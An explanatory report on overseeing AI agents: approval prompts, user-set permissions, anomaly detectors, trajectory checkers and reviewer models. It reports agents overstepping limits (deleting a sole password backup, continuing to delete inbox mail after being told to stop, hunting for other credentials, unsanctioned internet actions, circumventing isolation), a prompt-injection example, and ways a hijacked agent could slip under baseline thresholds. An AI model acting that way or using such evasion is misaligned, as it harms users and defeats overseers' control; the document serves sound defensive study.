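# Detecting unusual actions by AI agents, alerting users in time, and letting users set their own limits

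## AI agents, their actions and the points where they can be checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal a user has given it. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot can only draft one for a person to send. Agents now also change files, run commands and spend money, often while their users are doing something else. Overseeing agents means noticing unusual or unauthorised actions and stopping them or warning a person in time. It also includes the limits users set before an agent starts.

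### Arranging a trip

Suppose a person gives an AI assistant access to their email, files and bank card, and asks it to arrange a business trip. Google's help page for a consumer agent, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, lists "Plan and manage my business trip to London" as a sample task. Gemini Spark can search and answer email, read and delete files, schedule and cancel meetings, and operate a web browser, including on sites where the user has already signed in.

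An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is one action taken through a piece of software, such as sending an email or running a command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how this works under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. The program that runs the agent gets a list of tools from each service. When the model picks a tool, the program sends the service a request with the tool's name and the details of the call. Because the model only produces a request and other software carries it out, a checking program can sit between the two, read the request and refuse to pass it on. The checking program may misjudge what it reads, though, because developers write the descriptions of their own tools and no central authority verifies them.

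A trajectory is the ordered record of what an agent read, decided and did during a task. For the trip, it might show the agent searching the inbox for the meeting dates, comparing flights, paying for one, and emailing the hosts to say when to expect their visitor. Some problems are visible only in the trajectory as a whole. Opening a passport scan is sensible while booking a flight, and so is sending an email, but opening the scan and then emailing it to a stranger is alarming.

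A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. It could confine the assistant to a folder of travel documents, so that a mistaken deletion can't affect the tax records. It helps much less with the booking, which needs the open internet and a means of payment. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxing is safe, but someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

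A sandbox also doesn't govern what an agent does with the things it can legitimately reach. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the agents did not have to escape the sandbox to do this. The environment gave them more access than the testers meant them to use.

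The remaining safeguard in the trip case is a person. An alert is a message telling someone that something may need attention, whether or not the software has held the action back. An approval request is an alert that holds the action until a person allows or denies it. In Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales*, a reporter describes asking Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, to book a flight on the Southwest Airlines website. The agent chose the fare class, filled in the reporter's details, paused for confirmation because the reporter had asked it to, and then paid. The reporter didn't have to provide a card number because the browser was logged in to an airline account that already had a card stored, so people may give an agent the power to spend without quite noticing.

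### Before, during and after

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, argues that no single control can catch every failure. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* therefore recommends layers of checks before actions, during execution and across steps. For a single action, it is useful to distinguish between checks made before it runs, while the task is under way, and afterwards.

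Only a check before the action runs can prevent all of the damage. A fixed rule, a person, or a reviewer model (a separate AI model that decides in a person's place) can allow or block the action. This check delays the action, and the checker has to judge it from the request alone because it has had no effects yet. Developers therefore tend to skip the check for actions that are easy to correct. Claude Code, for instance, lets its agent edit files inside the user's project without a review because people can inspect those edits later in the version history.

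While a task is under way, a person or a program can check where a series of steps is heading. Spark displays the completed, current and planned steps along with the files it has read or changed, and the user can stop it or take over the browser. Pressing the stop button in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing but may not end the task. The agent decides how to proceed, possibly using a second browser on a remote computer. The user has to press a different button to cancel the whole task. Google also warns that the user may be unable to stop an unintended action when a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

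After the agent finishes, a reviewer can see the whole trajectory and its results, and can find problems that nobody thought to write a rule against. By then the problems can only be repaired, and some are much easier to repair than others. On a single trip, the user can delete a wrong calendar entry in seconds and perhaps get a refund on the ticket, but cannot unsend the email to the hosts. Partnership on AI counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and these are among the things people most want an assistant to handle.

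Later review also needs good records, which do not always exist. Partnership on AI's *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* found that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that, for this now-retired product, business customers' compliance logs included conversations involving the agent but not its individual actions.

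A check that finds something wrong can lead to four responses.

- Block the action. This need not end the task. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.
- Ask a person. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that shows the app and the proposed action, with buttons to deny it or allow it once. A stricter variant hands the step over entirely: Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* notes that the agent may ask the person to finalise a payment themselves.
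- Notify a person and let the action proceed. Southwest's confirmation email, which reached the reporter moments after the purchase, did this job, although it came from the airline. A notification is worth most when there is still time to cancel.
- Undo the action. In Spark this is largely the user's work: the agent's confirmation contains a link, and the user follows it and makes the correction by hand.

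### Who sets the limits

The maker of an agent sets the defaults. Anthropic ships its automatic mode with more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and disabling logs. Google designed Spark to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, makes purchases or submits web forms. Some agents have two makers, the company that supplies the product and the person who builds the agent with it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists "Always ask" as the default for actions that change something in an app, but for some apps the builder can switch this to "Never ask".

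Next, an organisation's administrator can set limits on an agent. OpenAI lets administrators choose one approval setting for a whole workspace or a different one for each app. These settings take precedence over the employee's own, so a saved approval does not override a workspace restriction. Members of managed workspaces also do not get the "Always allow" button that some personal accounts offer.

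Individual users choose from the options that remain. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to make the agent ask before every action, let it read freely but ask before making changes, or let it carry out low-risk actions without asking. Each choice is a standing rule, a limit set in advance that allows a kind of action, forbids it or requires the agent to ask first. Users can also tell the agent what they want in a prompt, as the travel reporter did, but nothing forces the agent to comply. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued when told to stop.

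The businesses that AI agents deal with also have their own rules. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. An agent could therefore stay within its user's limits and still break the airline's terms.

Limits of this kind work only against failures that someone foresaw. Madhulika Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at Partnership on AI, argues for monitoring agents as well as restricting them, because constraints alone "assume you can predict failures" and monitoring is meant to catch the ones nobody predicted.

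### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The first is overeager help, where the agent understands the goal and works towards it but takes a step the user would not have approved. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error during a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials to use.

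The second is an honest mistake about what an action will affect. An agent might mistake a resource that other people depend on for a test copy and delete it. The travelling assistant could make the same kind of mistake by cancelling a calendar entry that looks like a private reminder but is a meeting with six guests.

The third is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that checks the user's calendar and email to find a restaurant for a group dinner. The agent reads a malicious comment on a web page containing instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's mailbox and send it to the attacker's site.

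The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. An invented example is an assistant that uses the traveller's card to rent a server and run a copy of itself there, for purposes nobody gave it. Anthropic wrote of such behaviour in March 2026, "We don't currently see this in practice". Later events make that statement less reassuring. Besides the British tests, Bhushan cites an August 2026 report in which OpenAI described models circumventing isolation controls during research evaluations and getting into other organisations' systems. But these were evaluations, and the models may have been pursuing the task the testers had set, so extreme overeagerness would explain their conduct about as well as an independent goal would.

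Anthropic's response in all four cases is to block the action. That makes sense at the moment of the tool call, when the cause may be impossible to know. The cause matters more afterwards, because a clearer request may prevent another honest mistake but will do little to stop an attacker.

### Harm without hostility

Overeagerness and mistakes can cause unusual actions whenever a task leaves room for interpretation, even without prompt injection or a misaligned model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files: two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old backup that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. They also deleted the rubbish, so a test of whether they had completed the task would have recorded a success. The researchers class this as a failure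 of authorisation, because the agents had the skill to do the task but misjudged what the request permitted. They note that users rarely list what is off-limits.

Such an action is an example of overreach, which means any action beyond what the user's task authorised, whether or not it does harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured overreach in 286 simulated tasks based on 44 documented cases. In one, the user wants help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum, and the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Across four models and 6,864 trajectories, agents overreached 19.2% of the time. The researchers built every task around a known temptation to overreach and did not block the agent from acting on it, so this rate is weak evidence of how often agents overreach in everyday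 use. It does not support their inference that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them.

Their more informative comparison used 87 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version contained a planted malicious instruction, and the other contained only an ordinary pressure, such as those found in files, messages or the user's own settings. Agents overreached in 17.6% of runs with the malicious instruction and in 23.5% with the ordinary pressure. A successful attack may well do more damage, since the attacker picks the target, but it has to reach the agent first, whereas agents encounter ordinary pressures in their normal work.

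The harmless-looking causes are also hard to detect. Software that searches for signs of an attack will find none, and Anthropic observes that an overeager action looks like reasonable problem-solving that goes further than the user authorised. The result may look fine too. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks which emails could be deleted, and whose agent archives and deletes some of them while making the list. No important email is lost, but the user didn't get to make the decision and has no reason to expect the next batch to be junk mail too. The agents in the experiment did not reliably hold back when more was at stake. They overreached in 17.9% of runs where the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% where it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

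### Catching what matters, leaving people undisturbed

Having agents ask users more often is an obvious remedy, and some evidence supports it. In the same experiment, agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This is a correlation, and the simulated user always replied when asked. Real users are sometimes asleep or in a meeting, and they get tired of questions.

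Users also complain both when agents act without asking and when they ask unnecessarily. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 reports of failures from posts on the discussion site Reddit. In 4.2% of them, an agent had taken a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2% it had asked when it should have carried on. These shares depend on what people choose to post about, so they are a poor guide to how common each failure is. One user wrote that having to "babysit" the agent made the job take several times longer than doing it by hand. Leaving users to spot trouble themselves is not a promising alternative, because the 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice.

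A monitoring system therefore has to catch the actions that matter and otherwise leave people alone, and improving one tends to worsen the other. In Yan's experiment, an agent attempts 18 actions over a simulated day, 7 of which overreach. A system that asks about every action interrupts the user 18 times, 11 of them unnecessarily, while one that never asks lets all 7 overreaching actions through. The proportion of overreaching actions was chosen for the experiment and is high. A competent trip-booking assistant will make many harmless calls for each one that warrants a question.

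## What counts as unusual behaviour and how detectors find it

A detector picks out the few calls that deserve attention by comparing them with a stated standard, which may be the agent's past behaviour, a rule or the task the user set. An anomaly is behaviour that departs from that standard. In ordinary speech, "unusual" covers departures from any of these standards, and often anything dangerous as well. A detector that is good at finding one kind of unusual action can be useless for another.

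### Four senses of "unusual"

An action is rare for an agent if the agent has seldom or never done anything like it. It is forbidden if it breaks a rule that someone set beforehand, such as a ban on payments above £500. It is outside the task, or overreach, if the user's request did not authorise it. It is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off.

In practice, behaviour can have some of these properties without the others. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting from a different item each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The table compares this agent with three invented cases.

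| Case | Rare for this agent? | Forbidden by a rule? | Outside the task? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inventory agent retrieves a whole catalogue, 100 items at a time | Yes | No | Depends on what the user wanted | Depends on where the copy goes |
| A travel assistant uses a rail-booking tool for the first time, because the user wants to take the train | Yes | No | No | No |
| An assistant deletes 3,000 old newsletters at the user's request, despite a company rule against bulk deletion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
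| An accounts agent pays a regular supplier's invoice, on which a fraudster has changed the bank details | No | No | No | Yes |

The inventory agent causes no errors and breaks no explicit policy, so only its pattern of calls stands out. Whether it went too far depends on what the user meant by "100 items at a time". This could mean "show me a hundred and wait" or "get everything, in batches of a hundred", and the number of calls doesn't show which one the user intended.

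Detectors often treat the first use of a tool as a warning sign. Exabeam, a security company, lists it among the anomalies its software could flag. But every useful new tool has a first use, and the user asked for the rail booking. The newsletter case is different because the company may have good reasons for its rule, such as a legal duty to keep correspondence. If software blocks the deletion, the company will consider the block correct even though the user considers it a false alarm.

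In the invoice case, the supplier, amount and date are all normal, and the user asked the agent to pay. A detector that only counts payments will find nothing unusual. One that also records account numbers would detect a new one, so the "No" in the "rare" column depends on which details someone chose to measure. The deleted password backup in Qu and colleagues' experiment was similar, because agents normally delete files when users ask them to tidy a folder.

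A detector also can't tell from behaviour alone whether anyone authorised it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of software for finding unapproved agents on company computers, tested this with an agent and an ordinary program that ran the same script in the same way, with the same pattern of network connections. Only the remote service they contacted differed. Rules based on behaviour alone had to flag both or neither. To tell them apart, the detector had to know which service each one contacted, and somebody had to decide whether the company permitted it.

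Each sense of "unusual" therefore needs its own evidence. A detector can find rare actions using only logs of past activity, but it needs a written rule to find forbidden ones. To find actions outside the task, it needs the user's request and some way of interpreting it. Harmful actions are the hardest to detect because the detector needs facts about the world, such as who owns a bank account.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

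Statisticians also classify anomalies by form. *Anomaly Detection: A Survey* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) distinguishes three types, including point and contextual anomalies. A point anomaly is a single observation that stands out from the rest, such as a £9,000 payment by an agent that normally spends less than £200. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in certain circumstances. For example, opening a passport scan is normal while booking a flight but odd while tidying a calendar.

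A collective anomaly is a group of observations that are unusual together, although each would look normal on its own. One of the survey's examples is a heart trace in which a low reading, normal for an instant between beats, lasts too long. The inventory agent's calls are also unusual only as a group, since each one is a routine request for 100 items.

Designers can use this classification to work out how much information a detector needs, but not whether an action is wrong. A detector can identify a point anomaly from a single tool call, but it also needs the circumstances to identify a contextual anomaly, and a stretch of the trajectory to identify a collective one. With agents, the most informative circumstance is usually the user's request. Statistical methods handle a request like "sort out my trip to London" much less easily than a time of day or a location.

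### Baselines and deviation scores

The simplest detectors look for rare behaviour. They compare what an agent does next with a baseline, a statistical picture of the agent's normal behaviour.

The features to measure when building a baseline depend on the agent's job. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests tracking outgoing email and retrievals across different customers' records for a support agent. For a coding agent, it suggests tracking the commands run and the changes saved to the code. A generic threshold for both would produce false alarms for one and miss unusual behaviour in the other. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* adds measures of how an agent works, such as how many rounds of reasoning it uses, how often it picks each tool and how often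 it hands a task to a person.

The software then records these features for a while and calculates two numbers for each: the mean, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values usually spread around the mean. For a new value x, the deviation score is

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A score of 0 is average, and a score of 2 is two standard deviations above the mean. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at 2 standard deviations and a critical alert at 3.

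Suppose an assistant sends 12 emails a day on average, with a standard deviation of 4. One day it sends 40. The score is (40 − 12) / 4 = 7, far above the threshold for a critical alert. But the user is getting married and had asked the assistant to send the invitations, so the alert is a false alarm even though the detector correctly found a rare event.

The score measures how far a day's email count lies from the average and can't be read as the probability that something has gone wrong. If daily counts followed the bell curve, a day more than three standard deviations from the mean would come about once a year, and a day more than seven away about once in a billion years. But email counts come in bursts, because people hold parties, change address and return from holiday to a full inbox, so a score of 7 is weaker evidence than the bell curve would suggest.

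It can also miss harmful actions. If an attacker tricks the assistant into sending one extra email on an average day, with the user's passport scan attached, the count rises to 13 and the score is 0.25. Warnings start at 20 emails, so the attacker could get it to send seven such emails on an average day without triggering a warning.

Measuring more features would help, such as the number of attachments or of recipients the agent has never written to, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Even if a feature follows a bell curve, its value on a normal day will be more than two standard deviations from the mean about 4.6% of the time. With 20 unrelated features, roughly 61% of normal days would set off at least one warning.

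Baselines work best when the quantity they measure is itself the problem. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, wastes money whatever the user asked for. For such failures, AWS suggests starting with alerts at multiples of the baseline, such as when a session's reasoning uses five times the average number of tokens (the units of text companies pay for) or when an agent calls tools at three times its usual rate. The wedding invitations might trigger the second alert, but the user could at least see why.

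### Comparing a trajectory with its task

A daily count of an agent's actions omits their order and the reason for them. Some newer detectors are designed to capture both. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) presents one such design, developed after two simpler attempts failed.

All three attempts start by turning text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Advani first averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a trajectory and gave the result to standard outlier detectors. The best of them reached an F1 score of 0.69. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall, the share of faulty trajectories a detector catches, with precision, the share of flagged trajectories that are faulty. Averaging limited the score because one bad step among many good ones barely changes the average. Advani next trained the embeddings to place each task close to trajectories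 that suited it. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the method still ignored the order of the steps.

The final design has two networks side by side. One compresses the task description into 128 numbers. The other reads the steps in order, updating a running summary after each, and also ends up with 128 numbers. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original steps from that summary alone. Training minimises a combined loss:

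L = L(contrastive) + 0.5 × L(reconstruction)

The contrastive part trains the model to tell whether a plan suits a task. It compares the task's distance from its own trajectory with its distance from another task's trajectory. In its standard form, the penalty is max(0, own distance − other distance + 1), so it is zero only when the task's own trajectory is closer by at least 1. The reconstruction part measures how much the rebuilt steps differ from the originals. A network trained only on sensible sequences should rebuild those well and strange ones badly.

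Training used only good trajectories, 5,752 of them, because they are much easier to collect than examples of misbehaviour. Advani did need faulty trajectories to choose the threshold for flagging. On a validation set, the contrastive part alone reached an F1 of 0.82, the reconstruction part alone 0.75, and the two together 0.92.

For the main test, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good trajectories. In one example, a telephone company's agent checks roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades a phone and transfers a landline. In the faulty version, it also searches for new apps to download and checks for scheduled maintenance on phone masts. Advani also took 3,802 faulty trajectories from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 184 from Who&When, a set of failure logs from systems in which several agents work together. Advani compared the detector with general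 language models acting as judges.

| Detector | F1 on inserted errors | Recall on RAS-Eval | Recall on Who&When | Milliseconds per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 |
| DeepSeek v3.2-exp | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 |

Trajectory Guard was at least 17 times as fast as any of the judges and about as accurate as most of them on the inserted errors. The speed would matter for a company that checks millions of trajectories, but much less just before a payment, when a half-second wait is acceptable. The judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how the detector would compare with a current model.

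The results on the outside collections are less impressive than they look because neither collection contained any normal trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored a perfect 1.00. On the inserted errors, the reported precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.91 imply that Trajectory Guard wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the good trajectories, which would mean a lot of false alerts for an agent that rarely misbehaves. F1 also fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with eleven or more, and eleven steps is not a long task for a modern coding agent. Advani attributes the drop to compressing every trajectory into the same 128 numbers.

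This test counts a step as unusual if it doesn't belong in the task. Such a step can be harmless, like searching for apps in the telephone task. A high score shows that the detector notices these steps, but an overeager step that fits the task well, such as looking for another password after a failed login, could be much harder to detect.

### Finding the first bad step

Anyone repairing the damage also needs to know where a trajectory went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify the first bad step. They count a trajectory as anomalous if the agent fails the task through faulty reasoning or a faulty tool call, reaches the goal with pointless detours, or continues when the task is impossible or already finished.

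Records of agents going wrong rarely come with the error marked, so the researchers made their own:

1. They took 37,625 successful trajectories covering mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. A model discarded those with incoherent reasoning, which left 34,436.
2. They spoiled one step in each, preferably somewhere in the middle. They might replace a sound thought with a logical slip, give a tool the wrong parameters, insert a loop, or add a message that the task was complete and have the agent ignore it.
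3. A language model wrote the rest of the trajectory as if the agent had really made that mistake.
4. The number of the spoilt step became the correct answer.

This produced 31,742 faulty trajectories, each paired with its original. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the labelled type of error in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled step in 94.5%. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, to read a trajectory and write a verdict and the number of the first bad step.

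In use, the detector would check the trajectory every few steps. If it found an anomaly, the agent would stop, return to the state just before the bad step and try again. This avoids a full restart, but it works only if the bad step and any steps after it can be undone.

In early trials, models seemed to find the right step about 71.5% of the time, but many were guessing the number without identifying the error. The tendency to place errors in the middle may have made guessing easier. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the model named the right step and its description of the error resembled the correct one. They required only a text similarity above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a low threshold.

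On this stricter test, TrajAD located 53.75% of errors, while the general models, which had no special training, located between 3% and 9%. The gap in detection alone was smaller, with TrajAD catching 82.5% of faulty trajectories and the same Qwen model without the training catching 69.0%. A version of TrajAD trained without the simulated physical tasks detected errors in them almost as well as a version trained with them (an F1 of 83.1% against 83.8%), but it located only 38.3% of those errors, against 52.5%.

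Liu and colleagues conclude that general language models fail to locate errors "regardless of model scale". Their experiment can't support that, because the largest model they tried had eight billion parameters and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Part of TrajAD's lead may also come from the scoring, since it had been trained on thousands of correctly worded answers and the other models had been shown none. The experiment does show that a small, cheap model can learn to find mistakes of a known kind. TrajAD's three kinds of mistake don't include overreach, and an agent that reads private files on an efficient route to the right answer would not clearly fall under any of them.

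### A cheap pass over everything, a closer look at a few

Comparing sessions with a baseline takes much less computing than having a language model read every session, but it does not account for meaning. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, a service for companies that run agents on Google's cloud, combines the two methods.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a system in which statistical and small machine-learning models scan the logs of all sessions and flag the unusual ones. A language model reads each flagged session, decides whether it is a threat and explains why. The system then analyses the individual tool calls and their parameters. It sends the result to the company's security staff with a severity level and recommended actions.

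Both parts are useful in the case of the inventory agent. A statistical detector flags the long run of calls as unusual, but it can't determine whether the user wanted the whole catalogue. A language model may be able to determine that from the conversation, so the service works only if the company logs what users type and what the agent replies.

The system analyses logs while the agent keeps working, so it never slows the agent down but also can't hold back an action. Google calls the analysis "near real-time", which could be fast enough to interrupt a long series of downloads but not to stop a single payment.

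A layered design also misses whatever its first pass misses. Suppose, for illustration, that the statistical scan flags 80% of dangerous sessions and the language model recognises 90% of those. The system then catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and improving the language model can't raise the total above 80%. The payment to the fraudster's account could be among the 20% that the scan misses, because its numbers look normal, and the language model would then never review that session.

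False alarms should shrink by the same arithmetic. If the scan flags 5% of harmless sessions and the language model wrongly confirms a fifth of those, only 1% of harmless sessions lead to an alert. This assumes that the language model isn't misled by the same things as the scan, but it might be. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested language models on records of computer activity and found that they flagged many harmless events as attacks, apparently because of odd names and high volumes of activity. High volume also gets a session flagged by a statistical scan. The study did not test Google's system, and Google's overview gives no error rates for it.

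Few companies can use the service yet. Google announced it around the launch of its agent platform in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes it as working alongside an existing tool that looks for known signs of attack, such as connections to malicious addresses. In September Pogorelec reported that it was in private preview, and Google Cloud's overview still directs interested companies to a request form. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announce no wider release up to 23 November, although they never listed the private preview either. The service covers only agents that are built with Google's Python toolkit, run on its platform and have their logs in the United States. Google is also working on letting customers write their own detectors.

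### New agents and new models

All of these methods learn from examples of normal behaviour, and a new agent has none. AWS advises companies to collect two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, because detectors with too little history produce so many false positives that people stop trusting the whole system. A new agent therefore has no working baseline in its first weeks, when its owners know least about how it behaves. An agent created for a single job may never have a baseline.

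New tools cause a similar problem for detectors that learn from sequences. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors on agents that used tools missing from the training data. One detector reads the names of the tools an agent calls and replaces every unfamiliar name with the same placeholder. Because the placeholder never appeared in training, the detector had not learned how to treat it. Once fewer than about half of an agent's calls went to familiar tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed. The researchers largely fixed this by randomly hiding tool names during training, so that the detectors learned to handle unfamiliar ones.

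Normal behaviour also changes. AWS says that model updates, new instructions and new tools can all alter how an agent behaves, and it recommends automated testing after every model update. These updates are frequent; Google made four Gemini 4 models generally available on its agent platform between 13 October and 18 November 2026. Few companies would have adopted all four, but if a baseline takes four weeks to collect, the model can easily change during that time. If the new model does in one tool call what the old one did in three, every session will look abnormal even though the agent has improved.

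The usual remedy is to keep updating the baseline. AWS warns that a baseline fixed at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It suggests recalculating the baseline from the past week's data for agents under active development, and from a month or more of recent data for stable ones.

However, a moving baseline includes bad behaviour along with good. If the assistant that averages 12 emails a day has a baseline of 20 working days, adding the day it sent the wedding invitations raises the mean from 12 to 13.3 and the standard deviation from 4 to 7.1. The threshold for a critical alert then rises from 24 emails to about 35. An attacker who had hijacked the assistant could exploit this by sending slightly more emails each week, staying close to the recent average. Excluding confirmed incidents from the baseline helps, but incidents that nobody noticed remain in it.

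### Anomalies made to order

Real trajectories of agents doing serious damage are scarce, and companies rarely publish them. Researchers therefore make their own. Advani used GPT-5, and Liu and colleagues corrupted good trajectories. This gives them thousands of labelled examples, but it also means a detector can succeed by learning patterns specific to the method that produced the errors.

Advani acknowledges this risk of circularity, and other work suggests that it is serious. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector, developed using 35,000 synthetic traces, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign cases.

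Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors of hijacked agents on AgentDrift, a collection of trajectories that a language model had written, and then tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real agents facing planted instructions. They measured how often a detector rated a hijacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one, a test on which guessing scores 0.5. The detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them had scored 0.996 when the researchers both trained and tested it on AgentDojo, but it seems to have relied on superficial clues. Within each collection, features such as fixed attack phrases or the templates behind the text were enough to separate the hijacked sessions from the rest.

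The researchers did not test Trajectory Guard or TrajAD, and the two collections differ in several ways, including their tools and their definition of a successful attack. But the result is a reason to be more cautious about TrajAD's success on unfamiliar tasks. The simulated physical tasks were new to that detector, but their errors were generated by the same method as the errors in its training data.

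One detector, AlignmentCheck, did work on data it had not been trained on. It scored 0.930 on AgentDojo after training on neither collection. AlignmentCheck shows a general language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the newest step serves some other goal. It looks for actions outside the task, and what counts as outside the task varies less between collections than the wording of attacks does. Even so, Abbasi and colleagues calculate that most of its alerts would be false if attacks were rare.

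### What security teams call normal

Companies are buying these systems, but many still can't describe the normal behaviour that the systems should compare agents against. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% of security professionals said they couldn't establish safe baselines for AI agents, in a survey that the security firm Abnormal AI published in November 2026. However, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about two in five rated their organisations as very or extremely effective at it.

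Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in these answers. Its website, *Behavioral AI Email Security Platform*, advertises software that protects companies by analysing behaviour, and a finding that half the market can't tell what is normal could help sell it. The survey also measures how confident people feel, which may be a poor guide to how many incidents they would catch.

About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people, yet only about half kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for people's sign-ins. These answers seem to conflict, possibly because "non-human" also covers simple automated accounts, such as one that runs a nightly backup. Those accounts are far more predictable than a person, while an agent that plans its own route to a goal may be less predictable.

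A baseline can fail even for people with settled jobs. In the survey, a healthcare security leader described authorised users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A system that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag these users' normal work. Agents are harder to assess because they may legitimately open systems that the person who assigned the task never uses. Pogorelec notes that, to judge such an action, a security team may have to find out what task the agent had, whose permissions it used and whether the action served the task.

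Sometimes the team can't even tell which agent to ask about. The security chief of a software company described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The team may be able to see the network traffic from such an agent, but if another process created the agent for a single job, they may have no way to connect the traffic to a task or to the person who set it.

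## Reviewer models that approve or block each action

A reviewer model can avoid that difficulty because it works inside the agent's session, where the user's request is recorded. It reads the request and the agent's proposed action, then decides in the user's place whether the action can run.

A reviewer compares each action with what the user asked for and with written rules about dangerous actions. It doesn't need a record of the agent's past behavior, so it can work from the agent's first day. Software that uses a baseline would raise a critical alert about the wedding invitations, but a reviewer can find the user's request to send them and approve the action. However, a reviewer can easily miss a break from past patterns. In the case of the fraudulent invoice, the payment matches the user's request, and the reviewer has no record of the supplier's old account number.

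The AlignmentCheck detector works on a similar principle. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and let reviewer models approve or block actions live in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Both companies have published error rates, and outside researchers have since measured much higher rates on harder cases.

### Which actions get a review

As Anthropic described it in March 2026, Claude Code's auto mode sends only some tool calls to the reviewer. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review, as do edits to files inside the user's project. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and the launching of further agents.

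Some users had already told Claude Code to always allow certain commands. Auto mode keeps the narrow permissions, such as one for running a code formatter. It suspends those broad enough to let the agent run any program, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits to certain protected files now go to the reviewer even if they are inside the project, and the software now asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside its working folders.

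### A fast filter and a slower second look

Reviewing every action carefully would be slow and expensive, so auto mode reviews actions in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict, yes to block or no to allow, without reasoning. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately.

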